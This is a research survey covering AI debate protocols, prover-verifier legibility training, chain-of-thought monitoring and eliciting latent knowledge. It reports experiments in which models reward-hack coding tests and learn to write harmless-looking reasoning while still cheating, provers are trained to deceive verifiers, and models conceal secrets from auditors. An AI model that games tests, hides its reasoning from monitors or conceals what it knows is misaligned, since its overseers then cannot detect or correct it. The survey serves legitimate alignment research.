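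### Barnes's objection

Barnes was impressed by the technical work in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, but she wrote in June 2025 that it shouldn't be "a substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions up. She also found the title a bit misleading and expected it to change. The July 2026 version keeps the title, though its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem under certain assumptions.

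Jacob Pfau, who was working on debate with Irving, asked whether she meant that she had always known obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, or that the guarantee about Bob's computing power was too weak to matter in practice. If she meant the first, he thought the result should still change the minds of most other people who knew about the problem. Barnes replied that she had always seen it as a completeness problem. She said the difficulty was telling a certain kind of honest argument from a dishonest one, since anyone can stop the dishonest ones by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in her original post.

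She said a claim might lack a stable argument if errors can accumulate in the argument for it, as in a proof that needs every step. Irving agreed that the honest debater, Alice, needs an argument that is both stable and compact, and added that she must know the answers to her subclaims. Otherwise, she could satisfy the stability condition by rewriting the problem in an algebraic form whose parts nobody can evaluate.

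Barnes is right about the question she raised in 2020, since a debater who knows that a long, fragile argument is correct still can't win with it. But the theorem also guarantees a reward for honest arguments that are stable, including some too long to write out in full.

Other readers questioned the assumptions. One asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the two are meant to be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's thoughts or her context. He conceded that the guarantee fails if Alice is much stronger than Bob. Charlie Steiner asked about human judges with a consistent bias, such as rating cheerful claims as more probable. Irving called this a big issue. Debate is a faster substitute for a huge evaluation that people could in principle do in full, so a bias that would spoil the full evaluation can also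 spoil the debate. In a post that May, Irving had discussed ways to make protocols withstand some of these errors, using the same model of an expensive computation with a human oracle.

### Later results and uses

In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Alice splits the claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her split is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with odds that depend on how much each one affects the result. He doesn't need to know which are false. If Alice is wrong about the main claim, Bob catches her in each debate with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If she cites 99 papers at each of three levels and ρ is 4, the full tree has 970,299 end points, but Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing her in a single debate, so he is almost certain to expose her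 within a few hundred debates.

Their protocol also gives stronger guarantees. It works on every question, not just on average across many questions. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in the 2025 protocol Bob's winning strategy can depend on Alice's.

Li and colleagues also proved a limit that supports Barnes's reading. If the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρᵈ human judgements, real or predicted, to check it. This limit applies to any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could do better by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

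At MIT, Chen and colleagues kept the oracle but dropped the second debater. They object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which has a motive to be truthful. They show that a single prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same when a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. In one version, which assumes that the prover can't break standard cryptography, the verifier needs on the order of 1/ε human judgements. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. The robustness requirement is close to the stability condition, so fragile arguments are a problem for both debate and single-prover protocols.

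Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. For any question that a circuit of s logic gates can answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough, which is 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, Bob gives the number of one that is wrong, and the judge reads that number and checks the gate. For any question that debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs at most on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the input. But these debaters again have unlimited computing power, so the result saves the judge time but doesn't help with obfuscated arguments. The result also means that proving some question in NP needs at least log₂ n + 6 bits would show that it needs circuits of at least 8n gates. The best such bound the researchers knew of was about 5n.

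Plans for arguing that an AI system is safe also draw on the theory. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments as one of four ingredients that would together solve outer alignment, the problem of giving a system a training objective that rewards what people want. The others are debate itself, good human input and a guarantee that training explores enough of the possible strategies. Prover-estimator debate provides the part of the solution to obfuscated arguments that covers stable arguments.

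Practical training has made much less use of these protocols. Google DeepMind's 2026 mathematics experiment had a critic but no estimator. Li and colleagues mention large-scale mathematics training from 2025 in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. That resembles a short debate, but they don't report that it used any of these protocols, and they don't name any language model trained with prover-estimator debate. Brown-Cohen and Irving thought the protocol as written might be too restrictive for a working training algorithm. They recommended keeping its main features, such as letting Bob express uncertainty about where a mistake lies and rewarding Alice only when she predicts the direction of his errors.

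## Legibility, or writing solutions that a weaker checker can follow

In a debate, the judge relies on a second AI to attack the first one's answer. Researchers at OpenAI have also tried training a model to write solutions that a much weaker checker can verify without an opponent's help. They call such solutions legible. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a legible explanation as one that a reader understands well enough to spot any errors in it.

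A legible solution can still be wrong. OpenAI's announcement *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a solution to a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The solution correctly gives Shawna's age as 9, but then gives her father's age as 5 × 9 = 36. Anyone can follow this and see that the last step is wrong.

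A legible solution can also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't show the computation that produced the answer. Suppose a model has memorised that the father in a word problem is 45, and then writes out 3 × 3 = 9 and 5 × 9 = 45. The solution is correct and easy to check, but the model didn't use those steps to get the answer. This matters a great deal to someone who reads a model's reasoning to find out whether the model is planning to cheat, though not to someone who only wants to know the father's age.

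### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues adapted their method from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). That paper starts from interactive proofs, in which an untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that the answer to a question is yes. The proof system is complete if some prover can always convince the verifier when the answer is yes, and sound if no prover can do so when the answer is no.

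In complexity theory, a person designs the verifier's checks, but Anil and colleagues had two neural networks, a prover and a verifier, learn them by playing a game. The verifier earns reward for answering correctly, and the prover earns reward when the verifier answers yes, even if the correct answer is no. These rewards train the prover to help the verifier when the correct answer is yes and to deceive it when the correct answer is no.

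The outcome depends on the order in which the players commit to their strategies. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to whatever the prover's messages reveal, so the prover does best by revealing nothing. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the problem, it has to choose a rule that will withstand the best possible lie. Anil and colleagues proved that this version of the game reaches a stable state exactly when the players have found a complete and sound proof system. If both players commit at once, such a system is still stable, but so is a useless outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover.

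The researchers tested the game on small images that contained either a red or a blue plus sign. The verifier could see only part of an image, and the prover learned to send it the coordinates of the plus. When there was no plus of the right colour, the prover sent the coordinates of the most similar-looking patch, and the verifier learned to reject it. The researchers then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. The prover almost never succeeded, whereas a verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover was easy to fool.

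Anil and colleagues cite the 2018 debate paper but note that their own game has only one debater. They wanted the players to discover ways of proving things, whereas Irving and colleagues expected the contest between two debaters to provide the protection.

### OpenAI's training loop

Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. The prover and the verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, but training the prover had taken about a thousand times as much computing power. Each round went like this:

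1. The verifier trains to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using the answer key.
2. The prover receives a prompt that tells it to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and a sneaky prover for incorrect ones.
3. The new solutions, including the ones that fooled the verifier, go into the verifier's training data. Both models go back to their original weights, and the next round begins.

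The helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different prompts. V′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. If V′ is zero or negative, the prover's reward is −1. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ when the helpful prover's solution is right or the sneaky prover's is wrong, and −V′ otherwise.

This rule puts being convincing ahead of being right, which seems odd, but a reward that put correctness first worked worse when the researchers tried it. With that reward, the helpful and sneaky provers developed such different styles that a very small classifier could easily tell them apart. A verifier can then do well by recognising which prover wrote a solution, without learning to check it. Under the rule the researchers adopted, the classifier did little better than chance by the last round.

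As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. The researchers also trained separate sneaky provers to attack the finished verifiers. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, measured in training compute, no attack after the initial round succeeded within the 8,000 steps allowed. When the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size, some attacks kept working until round four.

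The loop failed at both extremes of verifier size. When the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover, training became unstable and the prover produced repetitive nonsense. When the two were the same size, the verifier didn't become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions became accurate but hard to follow. The researchers suspect that a tiny verifier can't check anything and that a large prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, but they couldn't rule out that badly chosen training settings caused the failures.

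### The test on people

For comparison, the researchers trained another prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less heavily optimised ones.

In the main human test, 75 paid checkers had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They made 15,983 judgements without feedback. As the prover-verifier rounds went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end they did about as well as they had on solutions from the starting model, even though the trained prover solved far more problems. So training with a checker that was much weaker than a person and made its own kinds of mistakes still kept the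 solutions readable for people.

This is encouraging, but the wrong solutions in the main test were unintentional errors by provers trained to give correct solutions. The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions comes from an earlier pilot with ten checkers. Their accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds, which suggests that tricks developed against a small model also work on people. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. The checkers were also limited by time rather than knowledge, since most adults can solve these problems. The test therefore doesn't show that legibility training would help people check mathematics they couldn't do themselves.

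### The legibility tax

The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as training for correctness alone produced. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports roughly 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for training on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. It matters because a developer under competitive pressure may not be willing to accept lower accuracy.

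Kirchner and colleagues thought they might be overstating the tax, since the same text served as both the model's working and its explanation to the checker. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way and training another to turn its working into a readable proof. Kim and Lee built this in February 2026, with much smaller models. They train the solver only for correctness and then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's solutions and earns reward when its final answer matches the solver's and the verifier rates the rewrite as convincing. If the solver was wrong, the reward penalises an especially convincing translation. A sneaky translator plays the same part as before.

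The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%. Kim and Lee's version of the original game, using the same base model, reached only 22.3%. On these figures the tax has almost disappeared, but the comparison with the original game favours the new method because the translator starts from a finished solution, while the original game's prover must solve and explain the problem at once. Kim and Lee acknowledge that letting that prover think first might remove much of the tax by itself.

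They also didn't test the translations on people, and one of their own examples gives a reason to doubt that the translations would help people check answers. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. By the eighth round, the faithful translator writes that yesterday's figure was 42 and today's was 126, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes essentially the same two steps and gives the answer as 126. Someone who relied on the written steps would have no more reason to accept the right answer than the wrong one. "Faithful" also means only that the translation reaches the same final answer as the solver, so it may justify that answer with different reasoning.

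### Readable reasoning as a safety property

From 2025, researchers also became interested in readable reasoning because it lets a second model monitor a reasoning model's written working, or chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. In March 2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) reported doing this at OpenAI while a frontier model was learning to code. The model had found two ways to pass tests without doing the work. A GPT-4o monitor that read its chain of thought caught 95% of these cases, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions.

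Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning is valuable, but developers could easily lose it. Current models have to write down long reasoning because they can't do all of it internally, and they write it in human language because they learned from human text. But more training that rewards only final results could make the text drift from ordinary English. Developers might also train the reasoning to look good, or adopt designs that let a model reason without writing anything.

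So far the drift seems limited. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a model grade the reasoning of five models on hard problems those models had solved correctly. Average scores ran from 97% to almost 100% for legibility, and from 95% to 99% for coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Their legibility is a weaker property than Kirchner's because it requires only that a person can follow the text, so confused or mistaken reasoning can get full marks. Even perfect reasoning gets zero if it is in German and the question is in English. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* likewise reports that reinforcement learning at the scale of current frontier models doesn't seem to reduce monitorability much.

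*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2026) is less reassuring. It describes models that were trained on flawed rewards and learned to exploit them, often without the monitor noticing. On some coding tasks, their reasoning shrank to short, uninformative phrases. A more capable monitor helped only if the text contained something that predicted the behaviour, which is one reason why the text's coverage matters as much as its legibility.

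### Whether this work came from prover-verifier games

Baker and colleagues list poor legibility as one way that monitoring can fail, and suggest that developers might build "prover-verifier game dynamics" into training to improve it. This borrows the game for a different aim from the original, but only as one suggestion in a list of future work, and their experiments don't use it.

Neither Korbak and colleagues nor Emmons and colleagues cite the two prover-verifier papers. Korbak's paper has 41 authors, including Irving, Barnes and Julian Michael from debate research and Shlegeris from amplification, but nobody from Kirchner's team. The simplest explanation is that this discussion arose separately, when reasoning models appeared and researchers noticed that they could read what the models were thinking. The debate researchers who joined it may have brought useful habits of thought, but we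 can't infer that from shared authorship.

Both groups engage more directly with process supervision, which Ought promoted, partly to warn about it. Ought had called the approach "safety by construction". Baker and colleagues reply that rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good can teach it to hide its intentions, and they support this with an experiment.

### When training teaches a model to persuade

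In that experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model to pass coding tests without triggering the monitor. At first it cheated less and solved more problems honestly. With further training, it learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and then cheat. The monitor caught almost none of this cheating, though the model still cheated at a significant rate. They recommend against applying training pressure to the chain of thought, even if that means accepting a less capable or more expensive model.

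Prover-verifier training is open to the same objection, since it rewards a prover for convincing its checker. It even deliberately trains the model to deceive. In the third round, one of the sneaky prover's high-scoring solutions calculated how much paint to buy for 1,150 square feet of wall, at 400 square feet per gallon. The solution otherwise looked careful, but it gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, and so rounded up to four gallons instead of three.

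Kirchner's team would reply that their verifier learns from each deception and that the answer key keeps the helpful prover from being rewarded for persuasive mistakes. Baker's monitor, which was GPT-4o with a fixed prompt, had neither protection, so the experiment doesn't show that a prover-verifier game would fail in the same way. But that reply depends on an answer key, and developers most need oversight on tasks without one. Kirchner's team did test a version in which the prover tried only to convince the verifier, though the answer key was still available to train the verifier. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but the pilot found no significant improvement in how well people judged the solutions.

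Another reply is not to apply these rewards to the chain of thought. Kirchner and colleagues warned in 2024 that training the chain of thought to be legible might encourage a model to hide its intentions, and they preferred a separate translator partly for that reason. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) also suggests training a model to translate another model's reasoning into text that people can monitor. For monitoring, it isn't enough that the translation reaches the same final answer, because a translator rewarded for convincing a verifier might replace a suspicious thought with one that looks harmless.

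*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that leaves the checker out of the reward, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. The model writes several chains of thought for the same prompt, each followed by an output, and each chain is rewarded for making its own output more predictable than the other chains do. A penalty discourages the model from changing which outputs follow from a given chain, so that it can't easily invent a private code. In a small coding model that had learned to conceal its cheating, the method raised the share of cheating that a monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Most of the cheating still went undetected, and Anwar and colleagues say that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't manipulate its reasoning.

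The most secure option is a verifier that doesn't learn. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts prover-verifier games, used mainly in training, with Self-Proving Models (2025), in which a hand-written verifier questions the model about each answer. That verifier has to remain reliable against every possible prover, and the approach works only where somebody already knows how to write down what counts as a proof.

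### Answers with no short proof

In the versions researchers have tested, the prover sends one message and the verifier accepts or rejects it. Both Anil's and Kirchner's papers compare this to NP, where every "yes" answer has a short proof. The answers to many important questions may not have such proofs. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but can't justify in words.

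Kim and Lee's method may help when a model has found a checkable solution but written it down badly. A translator can't remove the part of the legibility tax that arises when the only known justification is enormous or nobody can put it into words. In those cases, the model has to give either a less reliable answer that it can explain or a better one that the checker must take on trust.

Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a model which learned to be legible on problems with known answers would stay legible on problems without them, but they trained on only one set of problems and couldn't test this. They also proposed letting the verifier ask questions over several turns. They suggested having a single prover argue for "true" and "false" in turn, trying each time to change the verifier's mind. This is close to debate, and obfuscated arguments could still defeat it.

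## Eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it knows

Some answers have no justification short enough for a person to check, but people could still trust them if the model reliably reported what it knew. Suppose an AI manages a company's accounts and correctly predicts that next month's bank statement will look healthy, because it has worked out that someone is forging the statements. The owner needs to hear about the forgery but doesn't need to follow the AI's reasoning. What the AI knows about the forgery is latent knowledge, and training a model to report such knowledge is the problem researchers call eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

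### How debate research led to the question

Christiano came to this problem by asking how much debate and amplification would have to achieve. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he defined a demanding property called ascription universality. Roughly, a question-answering system has this property if it is better informed than any simpler computation. To apply the definition, an observer first ascribes beliefs to a computation C in any reasonable way. If C outputs 1 for some number, and would have output 0 had the number been composite, the observer can say that C believes the number is prime. If C plays chess, the observer can assume that C is trying to win and infer what it must believe about the position.

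A question-answering system A then dominates C if an observer who learns what both believe always sides with A. For any quantity X,

𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[A's estimate of X | Φ],

where 𝔼 is the observer's own expectation and Φ is information about the beliefs of A and C. If A puts the chance of rain at 70% and C puts it at 20%, the observer should say 70%. If C made a plan to trick A, the observer wouldn't expect the plan to work.

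In 2020 Christiano used the term "inaccessible information" for facts that a model may know but developers can't check. For example, a model that predicts what Alice will say may need to represent what she is thinking. Developers can compare its predictions with her words, but they have no such check on a report of her thoughts. Christiano doubted that debate or amplification could solve alignment alone, because he expected both to eventually miss some of this information.

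About a month later he was more hopeful, because of an idea he called learning the prior. A computer searches for background assumptions that people find plausible and that would have helped them predict past data. People then use these assumptions to answer new questions, with AI help if there are too many for a person to read. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes the hoped-for answers as those a person might give after learning from all the model's data, and calls the idea more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

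Barnes and Christiano reported on their debate experiments later that year and said their ultimate goal was to find a way to learn anything a model knows with a manageable number of human judgements. Their working hypothesis was that something can be known in broadly two ways, by reasoning step by step or by generalising from data. Debate checks the first kind of knowledge, though obfuscated arguments had just shown debate's limits. They hoped that something like learning the prior would help with the second.

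### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, is the main statement of the problem. Its example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with sensors and machinery too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI runs it. A predictor takes a camera's view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge some of these predicted videos, and a model learns to imitate their judgements. The system then searches many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good.

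Some of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might trap a burglar, while another lets the burglar take the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. Both videos show a diamond, so people rate them equally. But the predictor must have represented the trick, or it couldn't have predicted that the camera would go on showing a diamond. More cameras would help only until the search found a plan that faked the view from every camera.

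The owner could try asking the predictor whether the diamond is still in the room. To make this possible, developers add a reporter, an extra output that answers such questions using the predictor's internal computation. They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. For example, a weak AI might operate the vault and tamper with the camera only in obvious ways. Developers hope the reporter will keep answering honestly when people can no longer tell what the right answer is.

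To see how this can fail, suppose that the predictor and the human each model the world as a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each one's probabilities depend on certain others. Training could then produce either of two reporters:

- The **direct translator** works out which of the predictor's variables correspond to the human's. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, while the human thinks only of "in the vault" or "in the burglar's bag". The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports which of those places contains it.
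- The **human simulator** looks only at the actions and the predicted video. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

Their answers to "Is the diamond in the room?" would be:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A burglar takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
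| A burglar takes it and leaves a convincing picture | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain cases like the first two rows, where people can label the answer correctly. Both reporters match every label, so they have the same training loss, and nothing in the data favours the direct translator. Labelling mistakes would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them while the direct translator is penalised for disagreeing. If training produces the human simulator, the search will again favour plans that fool the camera, because the reporter will report that they succeeded.

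The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

### Proposing a method and breaking it

Christiano and colleagues studied the problem through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a way the predictor might work and a bad reporter that would do as well in training as the good one. The builder can argue that the scenario is inconsistent, or that training would still find the good reporter. If neither argument works, the builder needs a new proposal.

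The breaker's scenario can be unlikely, as long as it is possible. But it must show a clear failure, in which the model understands the question and knowingly gives a wrong answer about something as plain as whether a diamond is in a room.

One proposal was to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. If the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses, the operator might think of three and use one. An observer might think of three others, find no sign of them, and conclude that all is well. A reporter that imitated this observer would give the wrong answer and be penalized. The breaker replied with a simulator that checks every weakness a person could have thought of. This simulator finds the one the operator used and matches the operator's label, but it would still miss an attack based on some fact about transistors that no human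 understands.

### Why debate and amplification don't settle the worst case

The natural next step is to help people understand more, which debate and amplification were both designed to do. These methods might train AI assistants that do science and explain the results honestly. Christiano and colleagues set aside obfuscated arguments and every other known difficulty, and argued that even if this training works, it doesn't solve ELK.

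The researchers argue that there is no particular reason to expect the predictor and people working with their assistants to reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computing. The predictor learns by gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, which makes many small adjustments that reduce its errors. People and their assistants learn through hypotheses, experiments and arguments that people can follow. The researchers compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might take far more computing to train.

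So a bad reporter could simulate the best-informed person that debate or amplification can produce within the budget. That reporter would pass every test such people could set, but fail when the predictor used something they hadn't learned. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited outsiders to suggest solutions, gives the same reason, that gradient descent may build kinds of understanding that science can't match with similar resources.

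The counterexample depends on requiring that a solution cost only slightly more than training the unsafe system. A developer willing to pay much more might avoid the counterexample. Christiano and colleagues insist on the requirement because someone else may otherwise build the cheaper, unsafe system. Their reasoning seems right if the extra cost is enormous, but nobody knows how large it would be, and the counterexample doesn't show that debate fails on any particular task.

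Imitative generalisation was meant to close the gap by searching directly for the assumptions that predict best. The breaker replied that the best assumptions might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "burglar". For example, people given a perfect simulation of every atom in the vault would still have to work out which atoms were the diamond.

### Penalties for the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues could not separate the two reporters with better data, so they looked for differences in how the reporters compute their answers. Simplicity favors the direct translator, but only until the predictor becomes large enough. A human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, while a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary. The dictionary gets longer as the predictor gets more detailed, going from solid objects to molecules, then to atoms and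 fields, while the human's model stays the same size.

Another idea was to make the reporter use the early parts of the predictor's computation, because the human simulator needs the predicted video, which comes at the very end. The breaker imagined a careful burglar who rigs the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though it may still be stolen. A reporter trained to answer as early as possible could learn to say "safe" at that point.

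One suggestion from the prize competition was to reward reporters whose answers were harder to predict or depended more on the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the human simulator uses that internal state as a random number to choose among the stories that a person would find consistent with the video.

None of the strategies succeeded, but Christiano and colleagues thought some had come close enough to make them doubt there was any fundamental obstacle. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would substantially change how the problem looked.

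One of Christiano and colleagues' more speculative ideas was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. A direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's model of the world is, while a human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that would satisfy a person. If a training process could distinguish these reasons, it could penalise the second. They expected this approach to run into philosophical problems that alignment researchers had struggled with for years.

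The centre later worked on a formal account of such reasons, which it called heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument explains why a quantity has roughly the value it does, without the certainty of a proof. If one condition holds 10% of the time and another 20%, the default estimate is that both hold 2% of the time, until someone points out a connection between them. In the vault example, a heuristic argument might explain why the camera normally shows a diamond. If that explanation didn't cover a new plan, that would be a warning, even if no reporter could describe what was wrong.

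### Finding a direction for truth

The best-known early experiment on latent knowledge used a model's internal activations and ignored its outputs. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched those activations for a pattern that would separate true statements from false ones, without using labels that marked which were true.

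They turned each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". A probe (a small classifier that reads the activations) gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Exactly one of the two is true, so the probabilities should add up to 1, and the probe should be confident about which it is. Training minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

A probe that gives 0.5 to everything satisfies the first term but scores 0.25 on the second. One that gives 0.9 to one ending and 0.1 to the other scores 0.01 in total. The researchers also subtracted the average activation for each kind of ending, so that the probe couldn't simply detect the words "Yes" and "No".

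Across ten datasets and five models, leaving out a sixth that had already trained on most of the datasets, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%. The more relevant test put wrongly answered questions in the prompt to mislead the model. For the model UnifiedQA, this cut the accuracy of its answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So the activations still held information that the output no longer reflected. But the prompts didn't mislead most of the other models, so this evidence comes mainly from one model. The method also doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", and the researchers scored it using whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

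A deeper problem, illustrated by the vault example, is that a probe could satisfy the formula perfectly even if it had found a human simulator inside the model. Someone who thinks a statement is true will think its negation false, so what a person would believe is also consistent in this way. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes a more general version of this point. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, and the method assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge. Earlier work had shown that this assumption can be wrong.

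### Experiments in which the researchers know the answer

Researchers need an independent way to establish what a model knows to test whether a method recovers that knowledge or something that resembles it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses models trained to make mistakes in known contexts. If a model answers a question correctly in one context and incorrectly in another, researchers can check whether a probe still finds the right answer when the output is wrong.

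Weak-to-strong generalisation, which Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, tests the training method instead. A small model labels examples, making some mistakes, and a larger model trains on those labels. The researchers have the correct answers, so they can check whether the larger model copies the mistakes. In their experiments, it was usually more accurate than the small model. In the 2021 report's terms, a larger model that copied every mistake would resemble the human simulator, and one that answered correctly despite them would be closer to the direct translator.

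This is encouraging for the simplest strategy in the 2021 report, which was to train on the labels people can provide and hope the model generalises honestly. But a small model's mistakes may be hard for a large model to predict, so learning them would do little to improve its performance in training. Human mistakes may be much easier to predict for models trained on vast amounts of human writing.

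Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to conceal what they knew. One model, based on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, learned from 500 questions whose answers always suited a user of one gender, which it was not told and had to infer. Another gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. A third, based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, obeyed an encoded instruction hidden in the prompt. All three learned not to reveal the secret when asked.

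A smaller model then acted as the auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and had one guess, or five for the hidden instruction. Of the techniques tested, the most effective was to write the beginning of the secretive model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. A variant had the model write the user's next message instead of its own. When the prompts asked for the secret outright, these techniques succeeded more than 90% of the time for the user's gender and the hidden instruction. They worked much less well for the secret word, apparently because training had suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language helped.

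The researchers also tried turning the models' internal states into words. The logit lens takes the state partway through the network and shows which words the model would favour if it stopped there. A sparse autoencoder breaks the state down into many features, only a few of them active at once, that researchers can describe in words. On ordinary prompts, both techniques usually improved the auditor's guesses. The same information from the original model, before it had learned a secret, mostly didn't help, so the signal came from the secret. Both techniques were less useful when the model was asked for the secret directly, because a model can refuse to answer with little trace of the secret in its internal state.

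In an earlier draft, the internal techniques seemed much better at finding the secret word. The narrow training had left traces of the secret throughout the model's activations, and most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. Other experiments with planted secrets could easily have the same flaw. Cywiński and colleagues also note that a capable questioner might have uncovered these secrets in an ordinary conversation.

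People already have words for all the secrets, so the experiment tests whether a model can hide a fact, but not whether anyone can translate a concept that people lack. The best technique also relies on what the model writes. If a model had learned to continue "The diamond is" with whatever a person watching the video would believe, starting its reply with those words would produce the same false answer.

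### Which experiments came from the 2021 report

Researchers would probably have looked for truth inside neural networks even without Christiano's work. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* traces the linear probe to Alain and Bengio (2016), two years before the debate paper, and the logit lens dates from 2020. Burns and colleagues introduce their method as a response to training that rewards convincing falsehoods, a concern others had also raised. They and the 2021 report both use the phrase "latent knowledge", but that is only weak evidence of influence.

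Other links are easier to document. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* credits Christiano and the Alignment Research Center with identifying the problem it studies. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) cites both the 2021 report and Burns's paper. Cywiński and colleagues don't cite the report. They cite weak-to-strong generalisation and Bowman's sandwiching experiment for the idea of a weak auditor and a stronger model, and the sandwiching experiment is clearly connected to earlier work on debate and amplification.

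The problem also has earlier origins. Christiano and colleagues give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute "significant epistemic credit" for working long before them on ontology identification, which means matching the concepts in an AI's model of the world to human ones. Debate and amplification research added a reason to think the problem would remain even if people had excellent help judging arguments.

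### Is the worst case too strict a standard?

A method that fails in one contrived Bayes net might still work on every model anyone builds. Rejecting it could mean giving up something useful for a guarantee that may not exist. The results of weak-to-strong training partly support this objection, since a strategy that the breaker defeats in theory did better than its supervisors' mistakes would suggest.

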